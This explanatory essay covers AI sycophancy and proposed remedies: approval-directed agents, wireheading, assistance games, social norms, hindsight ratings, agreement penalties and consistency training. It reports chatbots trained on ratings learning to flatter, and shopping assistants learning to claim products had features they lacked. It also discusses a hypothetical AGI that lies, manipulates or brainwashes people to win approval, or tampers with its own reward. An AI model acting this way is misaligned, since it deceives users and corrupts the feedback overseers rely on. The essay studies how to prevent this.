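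Byrnes doubts that learning alone can explain why people find approval rewarding. He argues in *Social drives 1* that a learned desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. A child who cared about her parents' smiles only because they predicted food should stop caring about the smiles once she can feed herself. But approval also brings adults friends, jobs and help when they are ill, so it may keep predicting reward, and a learned desire for it could last into adulthood as the desire for money does.

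The two accounts would be easier to tell apart where approval has stopped bringing any benefit. A man may still feel proud when he imagines what his late father would have said. If his father's approval mattered only because it used to predict other good things, the pride should gradually fade. If approval is rewarding in itself and thoughts can trigger the reward, the pride could last for life. Anecdotes suggest that it often lasts, but old habits can also fade very slowly when nothing contradicts them. Nobody has established how quickly the pride should fade if the learning account is right.

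The learning account also explains why people can sometimes learn more from an immediate reaction than from waiting for results. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom may not live to learn from it, while a scolding would only make her cry. A young farmer whose crop fails next year won't know whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his own technique, but an experienced farmer can frown as soon as he plants the corn too close together. The young man would probably endorse that momentary disapproval later. He learns something useful from it because the older farmer understands corn and wants the crop to succeed. The friend at the dinner table could do the same for the woman with the bakery plan if he knew the shop rents on that street and cared more about her bakery than about a pleasant evening.

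## Design ideas drawn from human approval

An older farmer's frown helps a young farmer who takes it as advice about growing corn. If the young farmer only wanted the frowning to stop, he could plant a field badly and keep the older man away from it. A chatbot that learns from ratings can easily learn to avoid disapproval without doing better work, and several researchers have looked to human approval for ways to teach it to treat ratings as advice.

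One idea is to have a system judge each plan as a person would judge it now, instead of aiming for a good rating afterwards. Another is to choose where a system's pride in honesty comes from, if it can have any. A third is to treat praise as a clue to what someone wants. Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI that would learn the way he thinks people do, but with a reward function written by programmers in place of innate drives. The other researchers' proposals could apply at least partly to language models.

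### A judge inside the plan

In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

An agent that tries to earn a high rating later can end up doing something quite different:

$$a_{\text{later}}=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{after}}\mid a\right]\qquad\qquad a_{\text{now}}=\arg\max_a\ J_{\text{now}}(a)$$

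Here $\arg\max$ picks the action $a$ with the highest value. $R_{\text{after}}$ is the rating a person gives after the agent acts, and $J_{\text{now}}(a)$ is an estimate of the rating she would give now to a full description of the action. Deceiving her can raise $R_{\text{after}}$ but not $J_{\text{now}}$, because the description includes the deception.

With invented numbers, a chatbot's choices about the bakery plan might look like this.

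| What the chatbot could do | Her rating afterwards | Her rating now, given a full description |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the rent | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Praise the plan and leave out the rent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Praise the plan and talk her out of checking the rent | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent that seeks the later rating talks her out of checking, while an approval-directed agent mentions the rent. This result depends on the full description of the action, because an agent that predicted only her reaction to the words of the compliment would be predicting momentary approval and would still flatter her. Christiano's condition that Hugh considers the action at length brings the judgement closer to endorsement.

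Hugh's ratings also have to show how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur must either cross a bridge or take a longer road. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives the longer road 0.999 when the bridge is safe, that road's expected rating is about 0.999, and Arthur takes it. A thumbs-up button has the same fault as the first scale, because a user can't use it to show that one answer is slightly annoying and another could ruin her.

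Christiano thought such agents would fail gently. If Hugh doesn't care enough to rate carefully, Arthur does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might fix it. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough for an AI to predict that they don't want it to kill or manipulate them. A roughly correct agent would therefore ask its user what to do, and the user's answers would improve it. He says in a comment on Arbital that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this optimism, apparently because of how a system that predicts people would generalise.

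*Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), by the AI researcher Abram Demski, connects Christiano's idea to wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. An agent that tries to maximise the number its reward system will produce has a reason to rewrite that system. Programmers can remove this reason by having the agent score every plan with its current reward function. A plan to rewrite the function to produce a huge number then scores badly, because its results earn no reward under the current function.

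Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the number depends on a person's opinion, because the agent can then manipulate that person. An approval-directed agent applies the same remedy by judging a plan as she would judge it today, when she would object to a plan to manipulate her.

### Alex and his idol

Byrnes thinks that some people already work this way. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he imagines a man called Alex who is proud of his honesty and greatly admires another man, Hugh, who prizes honesty. (IDA is Christiano's proposed method for building approval-directed agents, which Byrnes doesn't think would work very well.)

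Alex would love to hear Hugh praise him, and he could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it. That thought is unpleasant, which counts against the plan, though Byrnes allows that Alex might go ahead for other reasons. The friend at the dinner table would be in Alex's position if he imagined the woman watching him notice the rent and decide to say nothing.

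An AI that checked its plans with an imaginary Hugh, as Alex does, would have to do so very often. Byrnes points out that a person going about his day considers several plans a second, and he thinks useful work by an AGI might require billions or trillions of evaluations. No human overseer could do that many, so the agent would have to learn an imitation of Hugh.

The imitation may be wrong. Suppose it rates one plan in a thousand as excellent when the plan is actually bad. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of meeting one of these, but an agent that considers ten thousand will almost certainly find one and choose it. Christiano hoped to avoid this by having the agent choose its internal steps by approval too, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for plans that fool him. One reader replied that Hugh's errors would then just affect the choice of internal steps instead.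 Alex has a similar problem, because he responds to his beliefs about what Hugh values, which may be mistaken.

The imitation may also not understand the plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to Hugh, so an imitation of him can't judge whether the idea is good. Demski also asks how approval-directed agents could compete with systems that plan further ahead. Christiano accepts that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, but replies that the user needs only to be close to the AI in ability, not equal to it. She could take days to check a decision that the AI made in seconds, use other AI systems to help her, or hand the job to people she trusts.

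For everyday sycophancy, the greater danger is an inaccurate imitation of the user, particularly one that has learned from her reactions to compliments. The imitation's lack of superhuman insight matters less, because nobody needs such insight to see that a rent figure is wrong. A chatbot could follow an imitation of its user and still give much better advice.

### No one to correct the imaginary judge

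Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, raised another objection by asking what feedback would correct the approval someone imagines if it drifted away from what is actually good. The imagined Hugh reacts however Alex expects, so he can't correct Alex with a frown as the real Hugh can.

He also doubted that people do difficult work for imaginary judges. He couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of a fictional or historical character, and he thought people in those fields mostly wanted one another's approval. He wondered whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann go into mathematics because others can check their results. If so, humans haven't solved the problem of a judge who can't follow the plan, so they make a poor model for an AI that is supposed to solve it.

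Byrnes replied that he was offering an example of something a brain can do and had no plan for building a safe AGI. He thinks some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He doesn't mind if this is rare, because one case is enough to study. He notes that the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird.

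This answers the complaint that few people behave like Alex, but not the question about drift. Byrnes says such a self-image develops from a lifetime of real approval, which suggests any correction has to come from real people too. Alex would need to meet Hugh now and then, and Hugh would need to know what Alex had been doing.

A developer could arrange something similar with a language model. One model could draft several replies, and a second could estimate how the user would judge each if she knew the real rent. The developer could then compare a sample of those estimates with the verdicts of people who had studied the same cases. In ordinary RLHF, raters also judge one answer at a time, but they often see only the answer and not what it leaves out. The developer's comparison would catch only mistakes that people can recognise.

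### Two routes to pride in honesty

Alex is honest partly because he happened to admire an honest man. Programmers who wanted an AGI to resemble Alex would have to decide how it should come to value honesty. Byrnes describes two ways this could happen, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is wonderful. He enjoys their approval, real or imagined, and learns about wine to get it. On the desire-first route, Bob loves drinking wine. When he meets someone else who loves it, he is delighted and comes to admire that person. Approval Reward then makes him proud of being the kind of man a wine lover would admire.

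In the person-first route, programmers would make the AGI care about Hugh's approval and would rely on Hugh to approve of honesty. Byrnes objects that they could choose whose approval mattered but not which of Hugh's preferences the AGI picked up. Suppose Hugh has expressed approval a thousand times, 950 times when the AGI was honest and 50 times when it only seemed honest. Seeming honest then explains the rewards better than being honest does, because it accounts for all thousand of them.

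Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. To predict how Hugh will react, a learner must already track how it comes across to him, but his immediate reaction often doesn't depend on whether it is telling the truth. Byrnes expects the person-first route to produce something like an ordinary drive for status, "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval". He doubts that the AGI would learn honest methods first, which would give programmers a chance to stop its training before it learned dishonest ones.

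Byrnes therefore leans towards the desire-first route, starting from an innate dislike of confusion and pleasure in understanding. This drive alone wouldn't make anyone honest, since a swindler also benefits from a clear view of the facts. But an AGI with it might enjoy other people's clear explanations, come to admire those who give them, and take pride in doing the same. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way. A friend with the same temperament would mention the rent because a wrong number in a spreadsheet bothers him.

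He thinks making an AGI want to be helpful wouldn't be enough. An AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. Even an AGI that took pride in being helpful might flatter people, because many people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing a disagreement. He would prefer what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would work out the dangers of advanced AI and tell people about them. This is currently his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail.

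The weakest step is the one from enjoying the truth to telling it. A person can love solving puzzles and still keep the answers to himself. Byrnes suspects that thoughts about one's own pleasures carry over into thoughts about other people's, which would make sharing a discovery enjoyable, but he hasn't worked out the mechanism. The pessimist in his imagined dialogue calls the whole scheme a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it would survive new technology or an AGI's changes to itself.

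Another reader asked how disagreeable nerds choose what to disagree about, and suspected that they unconsciously pick topics that will raise their status. If so, copying their temperament without their desire for status might not work. Byrnes replied that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them. This shows that status isn't their only motive, but it doesn't show how candid they would be without that motive.

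Neither route applies directly to language models, because nobody has identified anything in them that works like admiration. The warning about seeming honest does apply, as Wen and colleagues showed with their models. Rewarding a model for correct solutions in mathematics holds it to a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, but that won't necessarily make it candid about other subjects, such as someone's bakery.

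### Pride without equals

Byrnes's pessimist thinks people's honesty depends on some chance of being found out, and so doesn't expect a vastly more capable AGI to stay honest. Such a system could find lies with almost no conceivable way of getting caught, so the thought of exposure that stops Byrnes from lying would never occur to it. If the AGI also wanted people to admire it, it could alter their brains to make them adore it, which would be more reliable than deserving their admiration.

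The optimist replies that Byrnes is protecting his view of himself as honest and correct, and that he can fall short of that standard in private. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even if he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more.

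The pessimist also worries about gradual change. Suppose an AGI wants people to feel pleasure and is proud of following their norms. It might slowly shift those norms, without breaking any, until they allowed it to keep everyone drugged and blissful. The optimist answers that an AGI with any foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. Human cultures drift, he says, because nobody is in charge of them. The pessimist isn't convinced that concern for the distant future would outweigh what seems appealing now.

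Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the programmers get the arrangement right. His evidence comes largely from introspection, and he has never had unchecked power himself. His feelings about lying are a reason to think that pride differs from fear of exposure, but they are much weaker evidence of how long pride would last in a mind that had nothing to fear.

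Byrnes also sees a dilemma about whether an AGI's values should stay fixed. If programmers let the values change, nobody can predict what they will be after radical changes in technology. Locking some values in prevents moral growth and may leave the AGI with rules that fail in a changed world. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but notes that human societies face the same choice.

### Dogs, biscuits and messages

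Alex and the proud AGI both want approval, even if only from an imagined judge. A learner could instead use approval as evidence of what someone is trying to teach. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people expect learners to do this.

In the first experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to follow a path up one side and along the top to a house, staying off the four garden tiles. Each of 24 dogs made one move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

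Suppose that praise is worth 0.5 to a dog and scolding costs it 0.5. A trainer praises three correct steps along the path, scolds two steps into and through the garden, and praises the step out of it, which brings the dog back to where it started. The loop earns the dog

$$4\times 0.5-2\times 0.5=+1$$

A dog that wants only rewards should walk in circles to keep earning them and never enter the house, while a dog that takes praise to mean "that was the right move" will learn the path and go inside. A trainer who expected the dog to want only rewards would avoid rewarding it in a way that encourages circling.

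Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop that earned a dog a net reward. On average, the loop through the garden earned a dog 1.20 on a scale where the best single response was worth 1. The participants thought dogs cared about rewards, since 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one person whose responses would have suited a reward-seeking dog.

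Ho and colleagues also tested physical and verbal responses separately. Of 40 more people who could give only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, 36 created loops, as did 35 of another 40 who could give only verbal ones. The result therefore wasn't due to mixing the two types, and people seem to use even physical rewards to communicate.

People don't all mean the same thing by a reward. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded a dog for being on the path even if it was walking away from the house, as if to say that this was allowed. Similarly, a friend who praises a bakery plan might mean that the plan is sound, or only that it is good to have one.

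The evidence is less clear for a learner that improves. When 41 people trained a single dog that had performed perfectly for seven days, they praised it less, though they still praised correct steps. The reward for the garden loop was no longer clearly above zero. In a final set of experiments, participants taught real learning algorithms, some of which sought rewards. The researchers again report a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate.

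People who are punished seem to interpret punishment similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

RLHF first uses human feedback as information about what people want, to fit the reward model. It then uses the reward model's score as a reward that the language model learns to increase, much as a reward-seeking dog learns to walk in a loop to collect more rewards.

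### Working out what someone wants

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a model, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, but only she knows what that is, so the machine has to infer it, treating everything she does as evidence. Praise has no value to the machine in itself, because collecting more of it doesn't give her more of what she wants. Both may earn more reward if she teaches the machine and it asks her questions.

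The machine can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Suppose a chatbot starts with equal probabilities that the woman wants sound advice about her bakery and that she wants only encouragement. She then gives a compliment a thumbs-up. Someone who wanted only encouragement would do that 90% of the time, while someone who wanted sound advice but hadn't noticed the error in the rent might do it 70% of the time. The thumbs-up therefore raises the probability that she wants only encouragement from 50% to just 56%.

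Someone who already knew about the rent and wanted sound advice might give a thumbs-up only 10% of the time, so if she had known, the same click would raise the probability to 90%. A system that only counts thumbs-ups would treat both clicks equally, but this one gives less weight to approval from someone who lacks the facts.

The calculation is only as accurate as the machine's model of how people give feedback. If the chatbot wrongly assumes that she has checked the rent, it will conclude that she doesn't care about it and keep flattering her. It could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real objection as confusion. *Stable Pointers to Value II* raises the deeper problem that somebody has to define how much a person likes a plan, and a machine can usually manipulate whatever they choose to measure.

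Language models could use a rough version of this approach. They can look for clues in the conversation about what a user wants, and can ask whether she would like encouragement or a check of the numbers. The exact calculation is practical only when someone can list what the user might want and say how likely each wish is to produce a given reaction, which is rarely possible in an open conversation.

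### Whose approval should count

In *Alignment is social* (2025), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that it is a mistake to start from one person's judgement, as all these proposals do. She thinks that human societies work because their members coordinate on shared judgements about what is acceptable, and that these judgements shape the preferences developers try to collect. She wants AI systems to be able to enter a community and work out its norms, as a human newcomer can.

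She gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, because he can imagine how his employer, his neighbours and a court would react if he broke it, even though his contract doesn't mention vases.

The same reasoning applies to the bakery. People expect an accountant who reviews a business plan to check the rent, and if he doesn't, the client's delight with the review is no excuse. By that standard, the chatbot gave the woman bad advice, however much she enjoyed it.

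An audience member asked whether individuals already carry a model of their community's norms, which RLHF could extract. Hadfield agreed that they do, but said norms keep changing, as they did with mask-wearing during Covid, so a system can't learn them just once. For the same reason, she doesn't think a written list of principles is enough. A constitution needs courts to settle what its general terms mean.

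Her group is testing whether AI agents built on language models fit into a simulated community better when they pay special attention to what its members punish. Some of the communities have "silly rules", which don't directly improve anyone's welfare but help maintain the system of norms. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her ICML talk, also proposes training models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate, and having juries of ordinary people oversee what models do.

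Training on justifications risks teaching models to defend wrong answers persuasively, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to do. Debate might help if an opponent could expose invented evidence, but it would also reward whatever the audience found convincing.

A community can also be wrong, as the groups in Asch's experiments were, and it may not favour candour. Many dinner guests would think it rude to bring up the rent while everyone was congratulating the woman. Somebody still has to decide whether a chatbot should follow the norms of a dinner party and praise the plan, or those of accountancy and question it.

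Another audience member worried that institutions might drift away from people's interests once AI systems did much of their work. Hadfield replied that an AI can follow human institutions without having a vote in them. But she shared some of the concern, and pointed to the political influence that corporations have gained from their legal rights.

With juries, people would still set the standard, and jurors could judge a chatbot's advice without having received its compliments. They would also need the rent figure, because without it they could read the whole conversation and find nothing wrong with the advice.

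## Experiments in training on considered judgement

Like a jury, the person who asked a chatbot for advice could give a considered verdict on it. She might judge the advice better if asked a different question about it, or if asked later, when she knew more. Developers could then train a model on that more considered opinion. This would be useful only if considered opinions differ from immediate reactions, and researchers have found a measurable difference between the two on social media.

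### What people read and what they say they want

In early 2023, Twitter chose which tweets to show people by predicting how they would engage with them, for instance by replying or by lingering on a tweet for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this feed with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed, which it hid during collection, and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then read these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

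The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the newest tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile towards political groups, both by 0.24. Users said they liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people stayed on the site longer with the ranked feed.

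The researchers then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement feed, and less partisan and hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. People may therefore still prefer tweets that support their views, even when they stop to think about what they want to read. The two feeds didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

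The researchers avoided this problem by changing how they broke ties between tweets with the same score. Instead of choosing at random, they favoured the tweets that were less hostile towards political groups. The feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. Users hadn't asked for that rule, though, so part of the improvement came from the researchers' judgement.

Nobody used the reordered feed. Twitter had picked about half of the available tweets for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Users also gave their opinions right after reading, without finding out whether a tweet was true. Their answers are more considered than a click but fall short of endorsement.

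*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, similarly criticizes RLHF for having raters compare answers within a single session. One remedy is to show raters what happens later.

### Letting raters see the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tried this with chatbots that advised shoppers. A customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them.

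In the comparison condition, a rater chose the better of two conversations without learning how the purchases turned out. In the hindsight condition, the rater chose after a language model acting as a "world model" had simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television wasn't 8K. Llama 3.1 70B served as the world model and stood in for the human raters. Each training set contained 10,000 comparisons.

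The researchers scored each purchase independently of anyone's opinion of it. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest cost $800 scored 0.8.

Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their true score below zero, as the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both. The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

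| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

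Liang and colleagues explain the improvement by who predicts the outcome. A simplified version of their argument is

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state, such as whether the television is 8K, and $U(s)$ is how good the purchase is in that state. The variable $b$ is the rater's belief after the conversation, and $w$ is the world model's prediction, made without reading the conversation. Suppose the television isn't 8K, and the purchase is worth 1 with 8K and −1 without it. A chatbot that makes the rater 90% sure the television is 8K earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when scored with $b$. If the world model predicts only a 20% chance of 8K, the same lie earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when scored with $w$.

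The world model can be wrong without ruining the training, because nothing the chatbot says can make the world model's errors worse, but those errors still matter. If the world model gave a 60% chance that the television had the missing feature, selling it would get a reward of 0.2, which is better than selling nothing. In the shop, the answer was in a table, but to judge praise for the bakery plan, a world model would have to predict the rent, the number of customers and how well the woman runs the business. If it took the rent from her plan, its simulated future would contain the same mistake as the plan.

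Hindsight also removes only the need to predict the outcome. A rater who knows that the bakery lost money still has to decide whether the advice was bad, and a chatbot could make that judgement more favourable by telling the woman at the start that every good bakery loses money for two years. It would then be winning later approval through manipulation, the problem that approval-directed agents were meant to avoid. The shopping experiments were too simple to test for this, because a television either has the required feature or doesn't.

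Hindsight may also fail to reveal bad advice that leads people to do nothing. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been corrected. The same is true of a chatbot that talked the woman out of a sound plan.

The effect on ordinary sycophancy was small. On TrustLLM, a general benchmark, the sycophancy score (lower is better) was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

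Of the methods tested so far, this one is most like something people do. People often revise their opinion of advice after living with its results, and the friend at the dinner table may hear the woman's revised opinion when the rent bill arrives. The chatbot, however, is trained on imagined results rather than real ones.

### Learning from what users do next

Real reactions are available too, if developers are willing to settle for the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, then has to repeat that they wanted only a yes or no. With the complaint in view, the model can usually see what it should have written. The method compares the probability the model gives each token $y_i$ of its old answer with and without the user's follow-up $o$:

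$$\log \pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

If the model gave a token a 40% chance before seeing the complaint and a 10% chance after, the difference in log probability is ln 0.25, or about −1.4. Training then makes that token less likely. No rater has to score anything, but the hindsight extends only to the next message. If the model praised the woman's bakery plan, her next message would probably be a thank-you.

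*Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows how users' thanks can harm a model's training. A small model worked as a shopping assistant for simulated users and trained on attempts that seemed to have succeeded. In one set of five runs, an automatic judge picked these attempts based on the users' reactions. When the assistant failed, some users complained, but others thanked it warmly and left. One of those who thanked it had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant had bought nothing.

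Two of the five runs went well, with exam scores of 55 and 57 after 14 days, compared with an average of 62 when the judge knew the true results. In the other three runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In each, the judge had mistaken one to three polite goodbyes for success on the first night. Failed attempts eventually made up at least 96% of what those models learned from.

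Five runs with invented users can't show how often this would happen in practice. But when training takes people's reactions at face value, their politeness can introduce errors into the data, and the model can then produce more of the failures that people are polite about.

### A price on agreement

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a penalty from its account of how training increases agreement. For prompts that contain a user's false belief, the corrected reward is

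$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y)$$

where $A$ is again 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}}$, the ratio of the two groups' averages of $e^{\beta r}$, with $\beta$ again the strength of optimisation. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies $m_{\text{agree}}$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The odds stay where they started if this makes the two averages equal, which requires

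$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

The chatbot in the rent example accepted a false figure 30% of the time before training and 54% afterwards. It received a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the figure, and $\beta$ was 1, so the penalty is $\ln e = 1$. With that penalty, the acceptance rate stays at 30% after training. In the variant where a tenth of the corrections were excellent and received a reward of 3, the penalty is about 0.4 at $\beta=0.5$. It is zero at $\beta=1$ because training reduces agreement there even without a penalty.

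The paper proves that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary training. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of two corrections, so training still favours a kind correction over a curt one if raters do.

That depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and the paper acknowledges that real ones are noisy. People often imply their views, and an answer can support those views just by leaving something out. Suppose a kind correction receives 0.5 more reward than a curt one, and the penalty for agreement is 1. If the detector mistakes kind corrections for agreement more than half the time, their average penalty exceeds 0.5 and training favours curt ones. A strongly optimised model will also tend to learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

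Somebody also has to identify the prompts that contain false beliefs, because applying the penalty to true beliefs as well would discourage the model from telling people they are right. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper suggests using a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. This penalty will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

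Even a perfect penalty only stops agreement from increasing. It wouldn't remove sycophancy the model had already learned from pretraining or fine-tuning text. The paper's analysis of the penalty is theoretical, but it cites Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward and using best-of-N sampling.

The penalty for agreeing is purely an engineering device. Someone who knows she gives in too easily may try to discount her wish to agree, but there is no evidence in the brain research that people apply a fixed penalty.

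### The same answer with and without an opinion

In consistency training, a developer asks the model a question without mentioning anybody's opinion and records its answer. The developer then adds an opinion to the prompt, such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to respond as it did before. This method doesn't require a detector of agreement.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to produce the words of its earlier answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations while it reads the prompt, reducing the average of

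$$\left\|h_{\text{with opinion}}-h_{\text{without opinion}}\right\|^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The researchers compared these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewarded the model for preferring its opinion-free answer to the one it gave after reading the opinion. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy when a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

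| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Consistency training improved the open Gemma models by 10 to 15 points and Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, by 3 points at most. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points. Training the model on its own answers matters. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its accuracy fell from 90% to 66%.

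Consistency training is also mostly engineering, but it has a loose parallel in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, where students who wrote down their own answer first were less influenced by the group. Both give more weight to an answer reached alone. However, the students could still change their minds if they saw a good reason to, while consistency training rewards a model only for giving the same answer.

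The method therefore assumes that the first answer was good. If a model underestimates shop rents by half, it learns to keep that estimate after a user corrects it. The method also can't remove praise that the model gives whether or not the user states an opinion. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency methods could make models more sycophantic. The effect was strongest in base models and almost absent in instruction-tuned ones. The paper attributes the increase to sycophancy already being a consistent habit, which training for consistency strengthened.

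### When models stop listening

Consistency training pushes the weight a model puts on the user's opinion towards zero, but users are sometimes right. In the café example, an analyst who was paid to be accurate still put a quarter of the weight on his manager's opinion, because she knew something about rents.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured whether consistency training also makes models less likely to follow correct hints. They trained two small models with four methods, including BCT, ACT and a method from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that matches patterns of attention. To questions that the models got wrong on their own, they added a hint naming either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half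 of these questions. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

The training examples help explain why. The hint was wrong in 80% of them. Even when it was right, BCT trained the model to repeat its own earlier answer, which often differed from the hint. For one model, the two differed on 144 of the 239 questions with correct hints, so the training taught it to reject good advice. The researchers tried choosing the BCT answers according to whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened resistance to wrong hints.

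The resistance also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. Among hints that had originally been about equally persuasive, ACT removed 82% of one model's harmful hint-following when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models learned to discount a familiar kind of hint rather than to judge whether a hint was right.

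Their hints contained no evidence, so ignoring them was often reasonable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether suppressing sycophancy also makes models ignore evidence. When a model answered correctly, a user questioned the answer and suggested a wrong one. When it answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its mistakes when given the note.

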